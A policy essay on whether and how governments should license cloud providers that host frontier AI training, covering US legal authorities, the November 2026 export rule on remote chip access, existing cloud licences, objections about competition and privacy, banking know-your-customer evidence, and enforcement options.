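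The emergency is still in force, but on 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the AI order, which was part of the rule's legal basis. A Federal Register notice of March 2026 extended the emergency for another year. It lists the 2021 order among the steps taken under the emergency and marks the AI order as revoked. Commerce therefore still has a presidential instruction to make providers verify foreign customers, and the power to impose special measures. It no longer has an instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs, or an explicit instruction to make foreign resellers check their customers. The part of the proposal that matters most for AI therefore no longer has an order behind it, although a president could issue a new one.

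Court rulings have also narrowed what presidents can do with IEEPA. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorize tariffs. It had already ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges should interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. Neither decision appears to rule out identity checks. The tariff case was about whether a power to regulate imports includes a power to tax them, whereas IEEPA expressly allows the president to demand records and information about the transactions it covers.

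Special measures are more open to legal challenge. IEEPA does not allow the president to restrict the flow of "informational materials", such as films and publications, or personal communications. In 2020 federal judges in two cases relied partly on that exception when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok, which included a ban on hosting the app's data. A foreign company that lost its American cloud account could make a similar argument, especially if it used the account to publish something. The argument would be weaker for a company that used its account only to train models.

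The bigger limitation is that IEEPA applies only where there is a foreign interest. It could support checks on a Chinese laboratory that rents machines in Virginia, but not a licence for a data center that serves only American developers. Biden's order used another law, the Defense Production Act, to request reports from American developers and owners of large clusters. Commerce proposed a rule for those reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order. The Defense Production Act provides a much clearer basis for collecting information than for requiring permission. The government would almost certainly need a new statute to require a licence of the kind Microsoft described in 2023.

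### Export controls and rented chips

Export controls have a separate legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the rulings on IEEPA do not affect them directly. But renting out a computer did not count as exporting it, which left a gap in the controls. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, and it repeated this position in 2014.

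The Biden administration's last attempt to control the spread of advanced chips was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. It would have required a licence to send these chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how many could go to most other countries. It also created something like a cloud licence. A large operator could get advance approval to build data centers abroad if it met strict security standards, including those of FedRAMP's highest level, and kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. An approved operator could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

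These conditions were more demanding than most of what Microsoft had suggested for its licence, but they concerned where chips were and how well operators guarded them, and didn't require anyone to test a model before release. They applied to expansion abroad, so an operator with data centers only in the United States needed no approval. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

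The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under export law. Renting a chip to a foreign customer could then require a licence, just as shipping it does. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. Officials would decide which customers and chips to cover, so the bill's effect on providers would depend on the rules they wrote.

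In June 2026 the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican John Moolenaar introduced a narrower bill in the House, the Cloud Security Act. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, says the bill would let providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. But Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), citing the bill's text, reports that it would require customer checks to find out whether certain foreign entities are using American data centers to train AI models. Both could be right if providers had to check identities but could choose whether to report what they found.

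Cloud companies may need a new law even to report misuse voluntarily, because the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law from 1986, generally stops them from giving customer records to the government without legal process, with exceptions such as emergencies. Gottheimer said the bill would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report misuse. This would help providers that already want to report, but it would do little to make a provider report a large customer it doesn't want to lose.

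### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 the administration put a rule into effect without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, to get a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule does not treat renting out computing power as an export.

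A foreign data center that takes on such a customer after receiving the chips needs a licence at that point. Data centers already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next.

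Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 and a newer B200 about 36,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The rule counts the chips at linked data centers together, which makes it harder for an operator to stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

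This is far below what a frontier training run needs. At 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule also avoids a problem with training thresholds, because the operator only has to know how much hardware it supplies and to whom, not what the customer does with it. But the exemption for recommender systems brings the problem back, because an operator that relies on it has to know what the chips are running.

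To comply, exporters and data centers have to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly. Oddly, a data center in Malaysia now has to find out whether a large customer has a Chinese parent, while the matching duty for American data centers is still only a proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's official term for AI, describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around export restrictions. It also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

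The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. One likely reason is that when an American provider buys a chip and installs it at home, there is no export to license. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that China gets about 13% of its remote access to American AI chips from data centers on US soil. Most of that access is ByteDance's. The group expected ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's leading model, by the end of 2026. That chip count is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to 200,000.

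If the central figure is right, ByteDance rents roughly 180 times the amount that would trigger the rule abroad. Some of this may pose no security risk, because ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business and may be renting the machines for that, but nobody has to tell the government what they are used for. Rogelberg also cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries because American intelligence agencies can see more inside the United States. This would make the domestic gap less attractive than its legality suggests, but the government would still be relying on surveillance to learn something that providers could report.

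### State and federal bills on frontier AI

California nearly regulated how compute providers deal with American customers as well as foreign ones. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one part applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. Before letting a customer use enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down any models the customer was training or running.

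The shutdown duty went further than the federal proposal and resembled Microsoft's idea that a data center should offer a second place to intervene. But the bill defined a cluster by the same peak capacity as Biden's order, so it also would not have covered the 20,000-accelerator facility in the earlier example. Newsom's main public objection was to a different threshold, the cost and size used to decide which models to regulate. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. California's next major AI safety law, SB 53 of 2025, dropped the duties on cluster operators.

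The federal bills of late 2026 also focus mostly on developers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some models, subject to challenge in court. Stan does not mention a licence for data centers.

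By early December there were three other major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart from the other two | Closest part of Microsoft's 2023 licence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Government testing of models |
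| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release of an advanced model | The developer's licence to deploy |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for harm to third parties from models' unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Oversight during development |

All three proposals focus on the companies that build models. Transformer's comparison includes no customer checks or operating licence for cloud providers. Google would have duties under such laws because it develops frontier models, but a company that only rents out machines might have none. The proposals would also apply at a different stage from a cloud licence. Requiring approval before release does not stop a developer from training a dangerous model and using it internally, whereas the operator of a licensed data center could in principle refuse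 the training run. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to filling this gap by putting officials inside the developer, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Existing permission systems

Governments already license cloud services for reasons other than AI governance. In the United States, FedRAMP works as a licence to sell cloud services, but only to the federal government. Malaysia and China license cloud services more generally.

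| System | Coverage | Time | Cost | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that hold federal agencies' data | Often a year or more by the traditional route | From tens of thousands to millions of dollars | Protect government information |
| Malaysia's class licence | Providers incorporated in Malaysia or using a local data center | A registration, renewed yearly | About 2,500 ringgit a year, roughly $600 | Security and accountability to users |
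| China's telecommunications licence | Cloud services offered in mainland China | Up to 60 days for a decision on a complete application | Minimum capital of 10 million yuan to operate nationwide | State control of networks, data and foreign ownership |

The White House created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to assess the same cloud service from scratch. A provider first defines the boundary of the system it wants to sell and classifies the system by how much harm a breach would do. A low-impact system has to meet 156 security requirements, a moderate one 323 and a high-impact one 410, covering areas such as account access, encryption and incident response. An accredited outside assessor tests the system, and an agency official reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment. After approval, the provider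 has to scan for weaknesses every month and undergo a new assessment every year, and an agency can withdraw its approval.

FedRAMP has written standards, independent testing, continuing supervision and a penalty that providers care about, which are most of what a cloud licence would need. It is also slow, having authorized only about 350 services in the 13 years to the end of 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in January 2024 that providers' and agencies' costs varied widely, which accounts for the range in the table. In 2025 the program began testing a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks and does not require a sponsoring agency.

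The small number of applicants would help with a frontier AI licence, because a regulator would deal with perhaps a few dozen large facilities rather than hundreds of software products. A bigger problem is that a FedRAMP authorization covers only a defined system, and large providers often run separate versions of their services for the government. A company could have an excellent government cloud and train frontier models for a private customer in another data center that no FedRAMP assessor has visited. Assessors also check whether outsiders can get at the government's data, and have no reason to ask whether a customer's model is dangerous.

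Compliance with FedRAMP has also been mixed. In 2019 the GAO reported that 15 of 24 major agencies had used cloud services without FedRAMP authorization, and one of them had used 90 such services. These agencies had been told to follow the program, so a regulator should expect at least as much trouble with private companies. Providers that misstate their security can face fraud claims, but assessors still depend heavily on what a provider chooses to document.

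A general licence gives China's government a lot of power over cloud providers. Amazon and Microsoft offer their cloud services in mainland China through local companies that hold the necessary licences. This gives the authorities a Chinese company to hold responsible, and it shapes who can compete in the market. China's system offers little evidence about AI safety, though, because the licence serves different aims.

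Malaysia's licensing requirement is much lighter. Since January 2022, cloud providers there have had to register for a class licence, which carries the same general conditions for every holder. The government wanted providers to be accountable for the security of users' data. The fee is trivial for a company that can afford a data center. Foreign companies that serve customers from data centers in Malaysia have to register through a Malaysian subsidiary.

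The licence was not designed to track advanced chips, and it hasn't been enough to reassure US officials. In July 2025 Malaysia added a separate permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in its November 2026 rule as countries with an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Chips bound for those countries now need an American export licence, unless the company receiving them has US headquarters or a US parent and meets the reporting conditions.

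## Would licensing the cloud make AI safer?

The case for a cloud licence rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, because governments did not design FedRAMP or the Malaysian and Chinese licences to control frontier AI. The argument is fairly good for a narrow licence that backs up rules on developers, but poor for one that has to work by itself, because a cloud provider can't tell whether a model is dangerous and can't recall one whose weights are already public. The objections about competition, conflicts of interest and privacy are mostly reasons to design the licence differently. Weak regulators are a more serious problem, because a badly staffed scheme could be worse than none.

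### The case for a licence

Training a frontier model takes a facility that is expensive and hard to hide. If accelerators cost $30,000 each, the 20,000 in the earlier example would alone cost $600 million. A regulator looking for frontier developers could therefore start with a short list of buildings and their owners.

Few companies rent out computers on this scale. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

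| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The combined market share of the top three cloud providers has hardly changed in three years, though the market has more than doubled. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), their share was 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% a year after that.

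The cloud market is only moderately concentrated by the usual antitrust index, the sum of the providers' squared market shares. The index is about 1,360, and the 2023 federal merger guidelines set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800. But this figure covers all cloud services, including ordinary storage and databases. A regulator would care more about how many firms it had to supervise. A frontier cloud licence might cover a few dozen companies at most, while American bank regulators oversee more than 4,000 banks.

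The third argument is that a provider can stop a customer's job quickly, even if the danger appears halfway through training or after release. The white paper that Smith presented in December 2026 relies on this ability. It proposes that Congress authorize escalating measures in advance, from requests for more information and testing to, if necessary, restrictions on access to computing power.

The best argument, in my reading of the evidence on offer, would be the support a licence gives to other rules.

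Without help from cloud providers, regulators depend largely on what developers report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues point out that developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. If a cloud provider keeps honest records, a developer that wanted to hide a training run would have to deceive the provider as well as the government. Airlines play a similar role in aviation security when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding under government rules.

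Supporters have generally wanted the cloud licence, or something like it, as part of a larger system. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice backed a tiered federal licensing regime similar to the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023.

### Would it protect incumbents?

Early critics worried mainly about startups that build models. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) compared licensing to nuclear non-proliferation and concluded that it would benefit only incumbents. Axios (2023) reported that IBM told the White House licensing would present "an enormous obstacle". Endicott (2026) repeated the complaint in December 2026, writing in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire* that Microsoft's new requests looked like "pulling up the ladder on smaller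 rivals".

A high threshold addresses most of this concern for developers. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their measures would apply only to computing jobs that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that can spend that much can also cover the cost of some paperwork.

Small cloud companies have more reason to worry. Suppose a licence costs its holder $10 million a year in security work, audits and staff:

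- Microsoft's Azure business brings in about $133 billion a year, so the licence would take less than 0.01% of its revenue.
- For the owner of 20,000 accelerators, the licence would cost 1.7% of the value of the chips each year.
- For the owner of 760 accelerators, about the trigger in the November 2026 export rule, it would cost 44% of their value each year.

Most owners in the last group would give up the business or never enter it. This matters because a regulator would probably have to lower its compute threshold as algorithms improve. The regulator could avoid much of the harm by lowering the threshold only for identity checks and record keeping, and reserving the full licence for large facilities.

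Large companies have not supported licensing as consistently as the objection implies. In 2023 Google, like IBM, preferred to rely on existing agencies rather than create a new one for AI. In April 2024 Microsoft itself asked the Commerce Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the proposed customer-identification rule (Friedman 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Smith's suggestion of moving frontier compute to a national laboratory also seems a poor way to protect an incumbent. Still, a company can benefit from a rule whatever its motives, so it makes more sense to judge a licence by whether new providers keep entering the market.

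Kapoor and Narayanan's two main claims are also in tension, because a licence too weak to stop anyone from building a model can't do much to protect incumbents. Both claims could hold if honest small companies obeyed the rule and dangerous ones evaded it, which is the outcome a regulator should fear most. That outcome is less likely for frontier training than for small models, because evading the rule at the frontier would require a very large cluster.

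### Cloud firms as police of their rivals

The largest cloud companies all build AI models, own part of a company that does, or both. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, lists investments of nearly $14 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic, and at least $2 billion by Google's parent company, Alphabet, in Anthropic.

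Semafor described the resulting problem in September 2023, when the White House was considering requiring reports on large cloud customers. If a promising startup rented machines from Azure to build a ChatGPT competitor, Microsoft would have to report the startup to the government.

The report itself would probably do limited damage, since Microsoft already knows from its bills how much compute the startup uses. Letting providers decide when a customer needs further checks is more dangerous, because a provider could delay a rival's training run by several weeks and justify the delay as due diligence. Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that one large provider had pushed a startup down the queue for scarce chips to serve a big AI partner. No licence was involved, so providers are already tempted to favour some customers over others, and licensing would make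 that easier to justify.

The opposite bias, going easy on a developer the provider partly owns, may be worse for safety. If Amazon reported a serious violation by Anthropic, it could lose a major customer and reduce the value of its investment. A provider could easily do a poor job of noticing and reporting trouble, even though it would find a regulator's direct orders hard to ignore.

Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centers, so a rule requiring hosts to check their customers would have these companies check themselves. Some developers are also becoming cloud providers. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, had 3% of the cloud market in the third quarter and Anthropic had 2%, putting both in Synergy's top ten for the first time. Hosts can therefore give the regulator a second source of information for only part of the frontier, and in much of that part the host has a financial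 stake in the customer.

One of Ramzanali's two remedies for conflicts of interest in the cloud market generally is structural separation, which would stop a company that rents out computing infrastructure from also owning AI models or applications. The separated companies could not share staff or board members. This would remove the conflict, but it would mean breaking up Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which is a much bigger political project than the licence.

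The other is a neutrality rule, which would require providers to treat similar customers alike in access, price and quality of service, and to publish their policies on refusing service. They could not favour some customers when chips are scarce, or use customers' private data to copy those customers' products. The rule would protect only "lawful and reasonable use", so a provider could still turn away a developer that lacked a required permission.

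Cloud providers can stay neutral under a licence, provided that the regulator makes the important decisions. The law could set numerical triggers for checks and a deadline for each check, and let customers appeal to the regulator. Staff who handle the reports could work separately from the sales and model-building teams. Government inspectors or independent assessors would have to check developers that own their data centers. With these changes, the conflict of interest would limit what a regulator can delegate to providers, but it wouldn't make the licence unworkable.

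### Privacy and trade secrets

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in 2023 that stopping unapproved developers from training frontier models would require "Orwellian" levels of surveillance. The remark comes from a TIME article excerpted in R Street's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*.

He would be right about a rule that tried to find every unapproved developer. A system that covered a few dozen customers, most of them large companies, and used only billing records would be far less intrusive. Banks already keep much more revealing records about ordinary people. The Supreme Court largely upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping and reporting rules in 1974, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*.

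But there is pressure to collect more. Semafor noted that compute thresholds go out of date, and that replacing them with qualitative signs of danger would require cloud firms to spy extensively on customers. Microsoft's latest request is a step towards such monitoring, because Smith wants providers to report what The News International described as potentially questionable behaviour. Providers can already report some illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse, by matching files against a list of known examples, but no such list exists for questionable AI training. A cautious provider facing a vague duty and heavy penalties would probably report far too much.

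Even billing records can contain trade secrets. A competitor who learned when a laboratory started using 50,000 accelerators could estimate when to expect its next model. If the government collected such records from every provider, the collection would also be an attractive target for spies. Providers could instead keep the records themselves, automatically report only the largest runs, and release other records only when an official had a specific legal reason to see them.

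A more basic disagreement is over who should watch for foreign threats. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explains that Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers partly to hide behind American internet addresses, and that US law bars the National Security Agency from monitoring domestic networks. Supporters of customer checks think cloud providers can fill this gap. A civil libertarian could answer that Congress left the gap on purpose, and that paying or ordering private companies to fill it gets around the protection against domestic surveillance.

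The privacy objection rules out routine inspection of customers' code and data, at least until providers can verify facts about a job without reading it. The objection mostly doesn't apply to identity checks and usage records for very large customers.

### A host cannot judge a model

A provider can measure a training run, but it can't see whether the resulting model will help someone build a weapon. Officials would have the related difficulty of deciding what counts as dangerous. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief based on work by Neel Guha and colleagues, warns that there is no obvious or value-neutral way to put a term like "dangerous capabilities" into practice, and that in some cases doing so may not be technically feasible.

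Drug regulation shows what a licence would need. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug after trials that test a defined product for a defined use. Carpenter (2024) examines whether this approach would suit frontier AI and finds several areas of weak fit. The product is hard to define because a model can change after release and people can combine it with other software. The harms are also subject to Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody has a sound basis for assigning them probabilities.

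Under a cloud licence, a provider could check that a developer has the required permission, and refuse to run the developer's workload if it doesn't. This check would be useful, and it answers the complaint that providers lack expertise. A provider could do it without evaluating the AI system itself, just as a pharmacist can check that a prescription is valid without having tested the drug.

A pharmacist is useful because someone else has tested the drug and a doctor has prescribed it. A licensed cloud provider would have no equivalent of a prescription to check, because as of December 2026 no federal statute requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. A cloud licence adopted now, without rules for developers, could improve security and record keeping, but it would do little to stop a developer from building a dangerous model and would not be a substitute for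 testing models.

Even a complete licensing system would miss some harms. Kapoor told Semafor that facial recognition tools, which people have used harmfully, need much less compute than large language models and would probably fall below the threshold. A Brookings commentary on the 2023 proposals called licensing especially insufficient if it covered only the largest models. Both points are correct, but they are reasons to add other laws rather than drop licensing.

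### Can the regulator do the job?

A licensing office would need people who understand data center security, chips and AI models, and the companies it regulates pay such people very well. Without them, the office would either approve whatever applicants submitted or leave applications waiting for months. Approving everything might be worse than having no licence, since customers and officials would trust providers that no one had properly checked.

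Having few licence holders reduces the regulator's workload but raises the risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials would deal regularly with the same few companies, depend on them for technical information, and perhaps hope to work for them later. Stanford HAI also warned that a single powerful AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. It preferred outside audits under government oversight and reports of harmful incidents, which would let officials check companies' claims and learn about risks without a drastic increase in staff.

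Another danger is political misuse, which became more concrete in mid-2026. In June, Commerce officials cited a cybersecurity risk and used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use everywhere, according to The Next Web (2026). The government then pressed OpenAI to withhold its GPT-5.6 models from the public and give early access only to partners that officials had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by July.

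Smith thought the government was right to act on the Fable 5 warning but had only one tool available. Legal experts doubted that export controls, which predate models offered over the internet, would have survived a court challenge. Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought the policy looked like a licensing regime without legislation or clear rules.

Officials stopped the release without any licensing law, and the companies had no published standard to meet. Someone who distrusts officials could take this episode as a warning against giving them more power, but a statute could also restrain them by setting out the grounds for intervention, requiring written reasons and giving companies a quick appeal. Those protections are worth having even if Congress decides against a cloud licence. But a licence would also give officials influence over data centers that serve hospitals, newspapers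 and political campaigns, so the law would have to confine their powers to specified AI work.

Weak staffing could therefore make a licence ineffective, even if the idea is sound. Congress could reduce this risk by starting with registration and customer checks, which take less expertise to administer, and requiring prior approval only once the office can competently inspect a frontier data center.

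### Open-weight models

In 2023 Axios reported that some people feared open models would be the first casualty of licensing, because a licence needs a single point of control and open development is decentralized. Others make nearly the opposite point, that anyone can copy a released model and run it out of a regulator's reach. The first concern is about developing models, and the second is about controlling them after release.

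Before release, an open-weight model needs a large training cluster, much like any other model, so the cloud provider could check that the developer has permission or stop the run. A rule could still require the developer to test the model at release. Afterwards there may be thousands of copies, some on machines that no American provider owns, and cutting off the developer's account would not affect them. Providers could refuse to host the model for large customers, but a small group could run it on its own hardware or modify it with a modest amount of compute.

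A licensed cloud can control access to an AI model only while the model's weights stay secret, so the claim that it keeps access under control at every moment is wrong. This also makes security more important, because a stolen model escapes that control just as a published one does.

A licence could still delay misuse by several months if open-weight developers take that long to match a new frontier capability. Microsoft also assumes a lag in its white paper, where it expects powerful capabilities to spread and wants governments and industry to use the interval to strengthen the systems that attackers would target. The delay is worth the burden of licensing only if they do this. Banning open weights would extend the delay, at least for American models, but would also take useful tools away from researchers and small companies. Constantin reported that Microsoft would leave open-weight models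 out of government testing because smaller developers couldn't meet the rules. That concern is reasonable for models well below the frontier, but it is a poor reason to exempt a model that matches the best closed ones.

### What bank checks cost and catch

Banks have checked customers for the government longer than any other private companies, and the results are not very encouraging. American financial institutions spend tens of billions of dollars a year to comply with rules against financial crime. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seize about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering, calculated in 2020 that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered.

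These numbers don't measure deterrence. If customer checks persuade a criminal not to open an account, there is nothing to seize. The reports also help with investigations that banks never hear about. In a 2020 survey by the Government Accountability Office, most respondents from six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used them. So the checks probably prevent more crime than the seizure figures suggest, but there is no good estimate of how much.

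The evidence on false alarms is better. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 financial institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the median institution that kept track, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held across all 19, there would have been about 25,600 inquiries, or one for every 625 alerts. The institute had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful, and police can use a report without contacting the bank, but the ratio is still poor.

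A frontier cloud scheme should do better on this measure. Banks look for small sums among millions of ordinary customers, whereas a cloud provider might have ten or twenty customers above a high threshold and could assign a person to each. This advantage shrinks as the threshold falls. The 2024 Commerce proposal had no minimum size, which made it much closer to the banking model. Fortune (2024) compared its burden on providers to that of the strict rules for financial companies.

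Banking also shows that checks on ownership can easily fail. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for the proper identification that international standards required, and in 22% they asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens did better than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

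A foreign government that wanted frontier compute could afford a more convincing front company than those researchers had. Under the 25% ownership test that Egan and Heim suggested for cloud customers, five investors with 20% each would all fall below the threshold, and the provider would have to work out whether any of them had substantial control. A regulator could at least repeat the experiment by sending fake customers to providers and publishing how many were accepted.

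Bryson Bort, a cybersecurity specialist who founded the company SCYTHE, has a similarly modest view of checks on cloud customers. He told The Record that such a check "adds a step, but doesn't unilaterally solve it". For AI, an extra step could be worth having if it costs little and applies to few customers. The banking evidence is a good reason to keep the scheme that small.

### A licence or a simpler duty

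Many of the benefits supporters claim don't require a licence. Congress could require providers to identify large customers, keep records and stop a job when officially ordered to, and could fine those that refuse. Recent proposals have moved in this direction. Ramzanali wants far heavier regulation of cloud companies, but on AI he would have Congress order the Commerce Department to finish its customer-identification rule without the duty to report AI training. Civil society groups had argued that this duty did not reflect proven risks and would be hard to administer. In its 2026 requests, Microsoft also emphasises customer checks and a power to halt releases.

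Removing the reporting duty seems like a mistake if the aim is AI safety, because officials would not learn from identity checks alone that a large training run was under way. But the duty could be limited to a brief notice for training runs above a clear compute threshold, and it would not require a licence.

Requiring permission in advance adds most where a first failure is irreversible. A regulator can fine a provider for poor records and demand better ones, but no fine will recover the weights of a frontier model once a provider has let a foreign intelligence service steal them. This is a good reason to inspect and approve a data center's security before it holds such a model, even if ordinary rules cover every other duty. A licence limited to security would be narrower than the one Microsoft described in 2023 and easier to administer, since inspectors can test locks, networks and staff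 access without first agreeing on what makes a model dangerous.

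## How would a cloud licence be enforced, and how could it be avoided?

The Bureau of Industry and Security would probably enforce a cloud licence, since it proposed the unfinished customer-identification rule and issued the export rule of November 2026. An agency of its size could supervise a few dozen large data centers in the United States, but tracing American chips through foreign resellers and shell companies is much harder. In December 2026, prosecutors announced criminal charges that illustrate the difficulty, over chips allegedly smuggled for the cloud company Megaspeed.

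### From registration to inspection

Enforcement would start with a register of every facility above the size limit and the company responsible for it. That company can be hard to identify. In guidance on the January 2025 diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that one party may own the building while others guard it, own the chips, run the software security or use the compute. It asked the owner of the chips to apply for approval. A cloud licence could do the same if it also required the owner to bind the other companies by contract. Otherwise, each company could blame another when an inspector found a fault.

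Even if owners didn't come forward, a regulator should find most omissions from the register inside the United States by comparing it with chip sales and power records. Chip makers know whom they sell to, and electricity companies know who asks for a large connection. The 20,000 accelerators in the earlier example would draw roughly 30 megawatts with cooling, about as much as 25,000 American homes.

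A registered operator would keep records of who used which machines, and notify the regulator of any job above the reporting threshold. An inspector can test these records, without access to anyone's code, by checking whether they account for all of the cluster's chip-hours. The example cluster provides 175.2 million chip-hours a year. If billing records account for 140 million of them and maintenance logs for another 15 million, 20.2 million are missing. That equals the whole cluster running for 42 days, enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. The chips may have been idle, which the power records should show, or someone may have run a job without reporting it.

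The US government has some experience of approving data centers in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed exporters to ship chips to pre-approved data centers abroad without applying for a licence each time. Companies in the wider program must accept on-site reviews by US officials. A data center that loses its approval needs individual licences again, which slows its growth but leaves its existing chips running.

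### Penalties short of withdrawal

A fine would usually be enough for a missing record or a late report. Current export control law allows a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The flat amount would be too small to deter Microsoft or Amazon, but a provider that broke the rules on a $500 million contract could owe $1 billion. The statute creating a cloud licence would need to include similar penalties.

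Withdrawing a licence is the most severe penalty and the hardest to use. In theory a provider that lost its licence could still store a hospital's records, because the licence would cover only specified AI work. But it would cover the AI models that hospitals, banks and government agencies run in the same data centers. These customers may have built their software around one model, and can't always replace it within weeks. Even short interruptions do damage. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centers disrupted thousands of companies, including British banks, for much of the day.

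A large cloud provider could reasonably expect the authorities to be cautious about punishing it, a problem bank regulators have had for years. In 2012 HSBC admitted to failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. The Justice Department settled for $1.9 billion and did not prosecute, and a congressional report later found that officials had worried about how a prosecution would affect the financial system.

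The TD Bank case of 2024 is a better model for enforcing a cloud licence. The bank had left about 92% of its transaction volume without automated monitoring for six years. It pleaded guilty and paid about $3 billion, and a regulator capped the assets of its American retail banks at $434 billion. Depositors kept their accounts, but the bank couldn't grow past the cap until it fixed the problem. A cloud regulator could similarly cap the number of accelerators a provider may operate.

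| Sanction | What it would stop | Who else it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine scaled to the contract | Nothing directly | Almost nobody |
| Cap on accelerators | The provider's expansion | Customers who need more capacity |
| Ban on new frontier customers | New frontier contracts | Developers looking for a host |
| Suspension of training | Training runs at one site or for one customer | The developers whose runs stop |
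| Full withdrawal | All licensed work | Everyone who relies on models hosted there |

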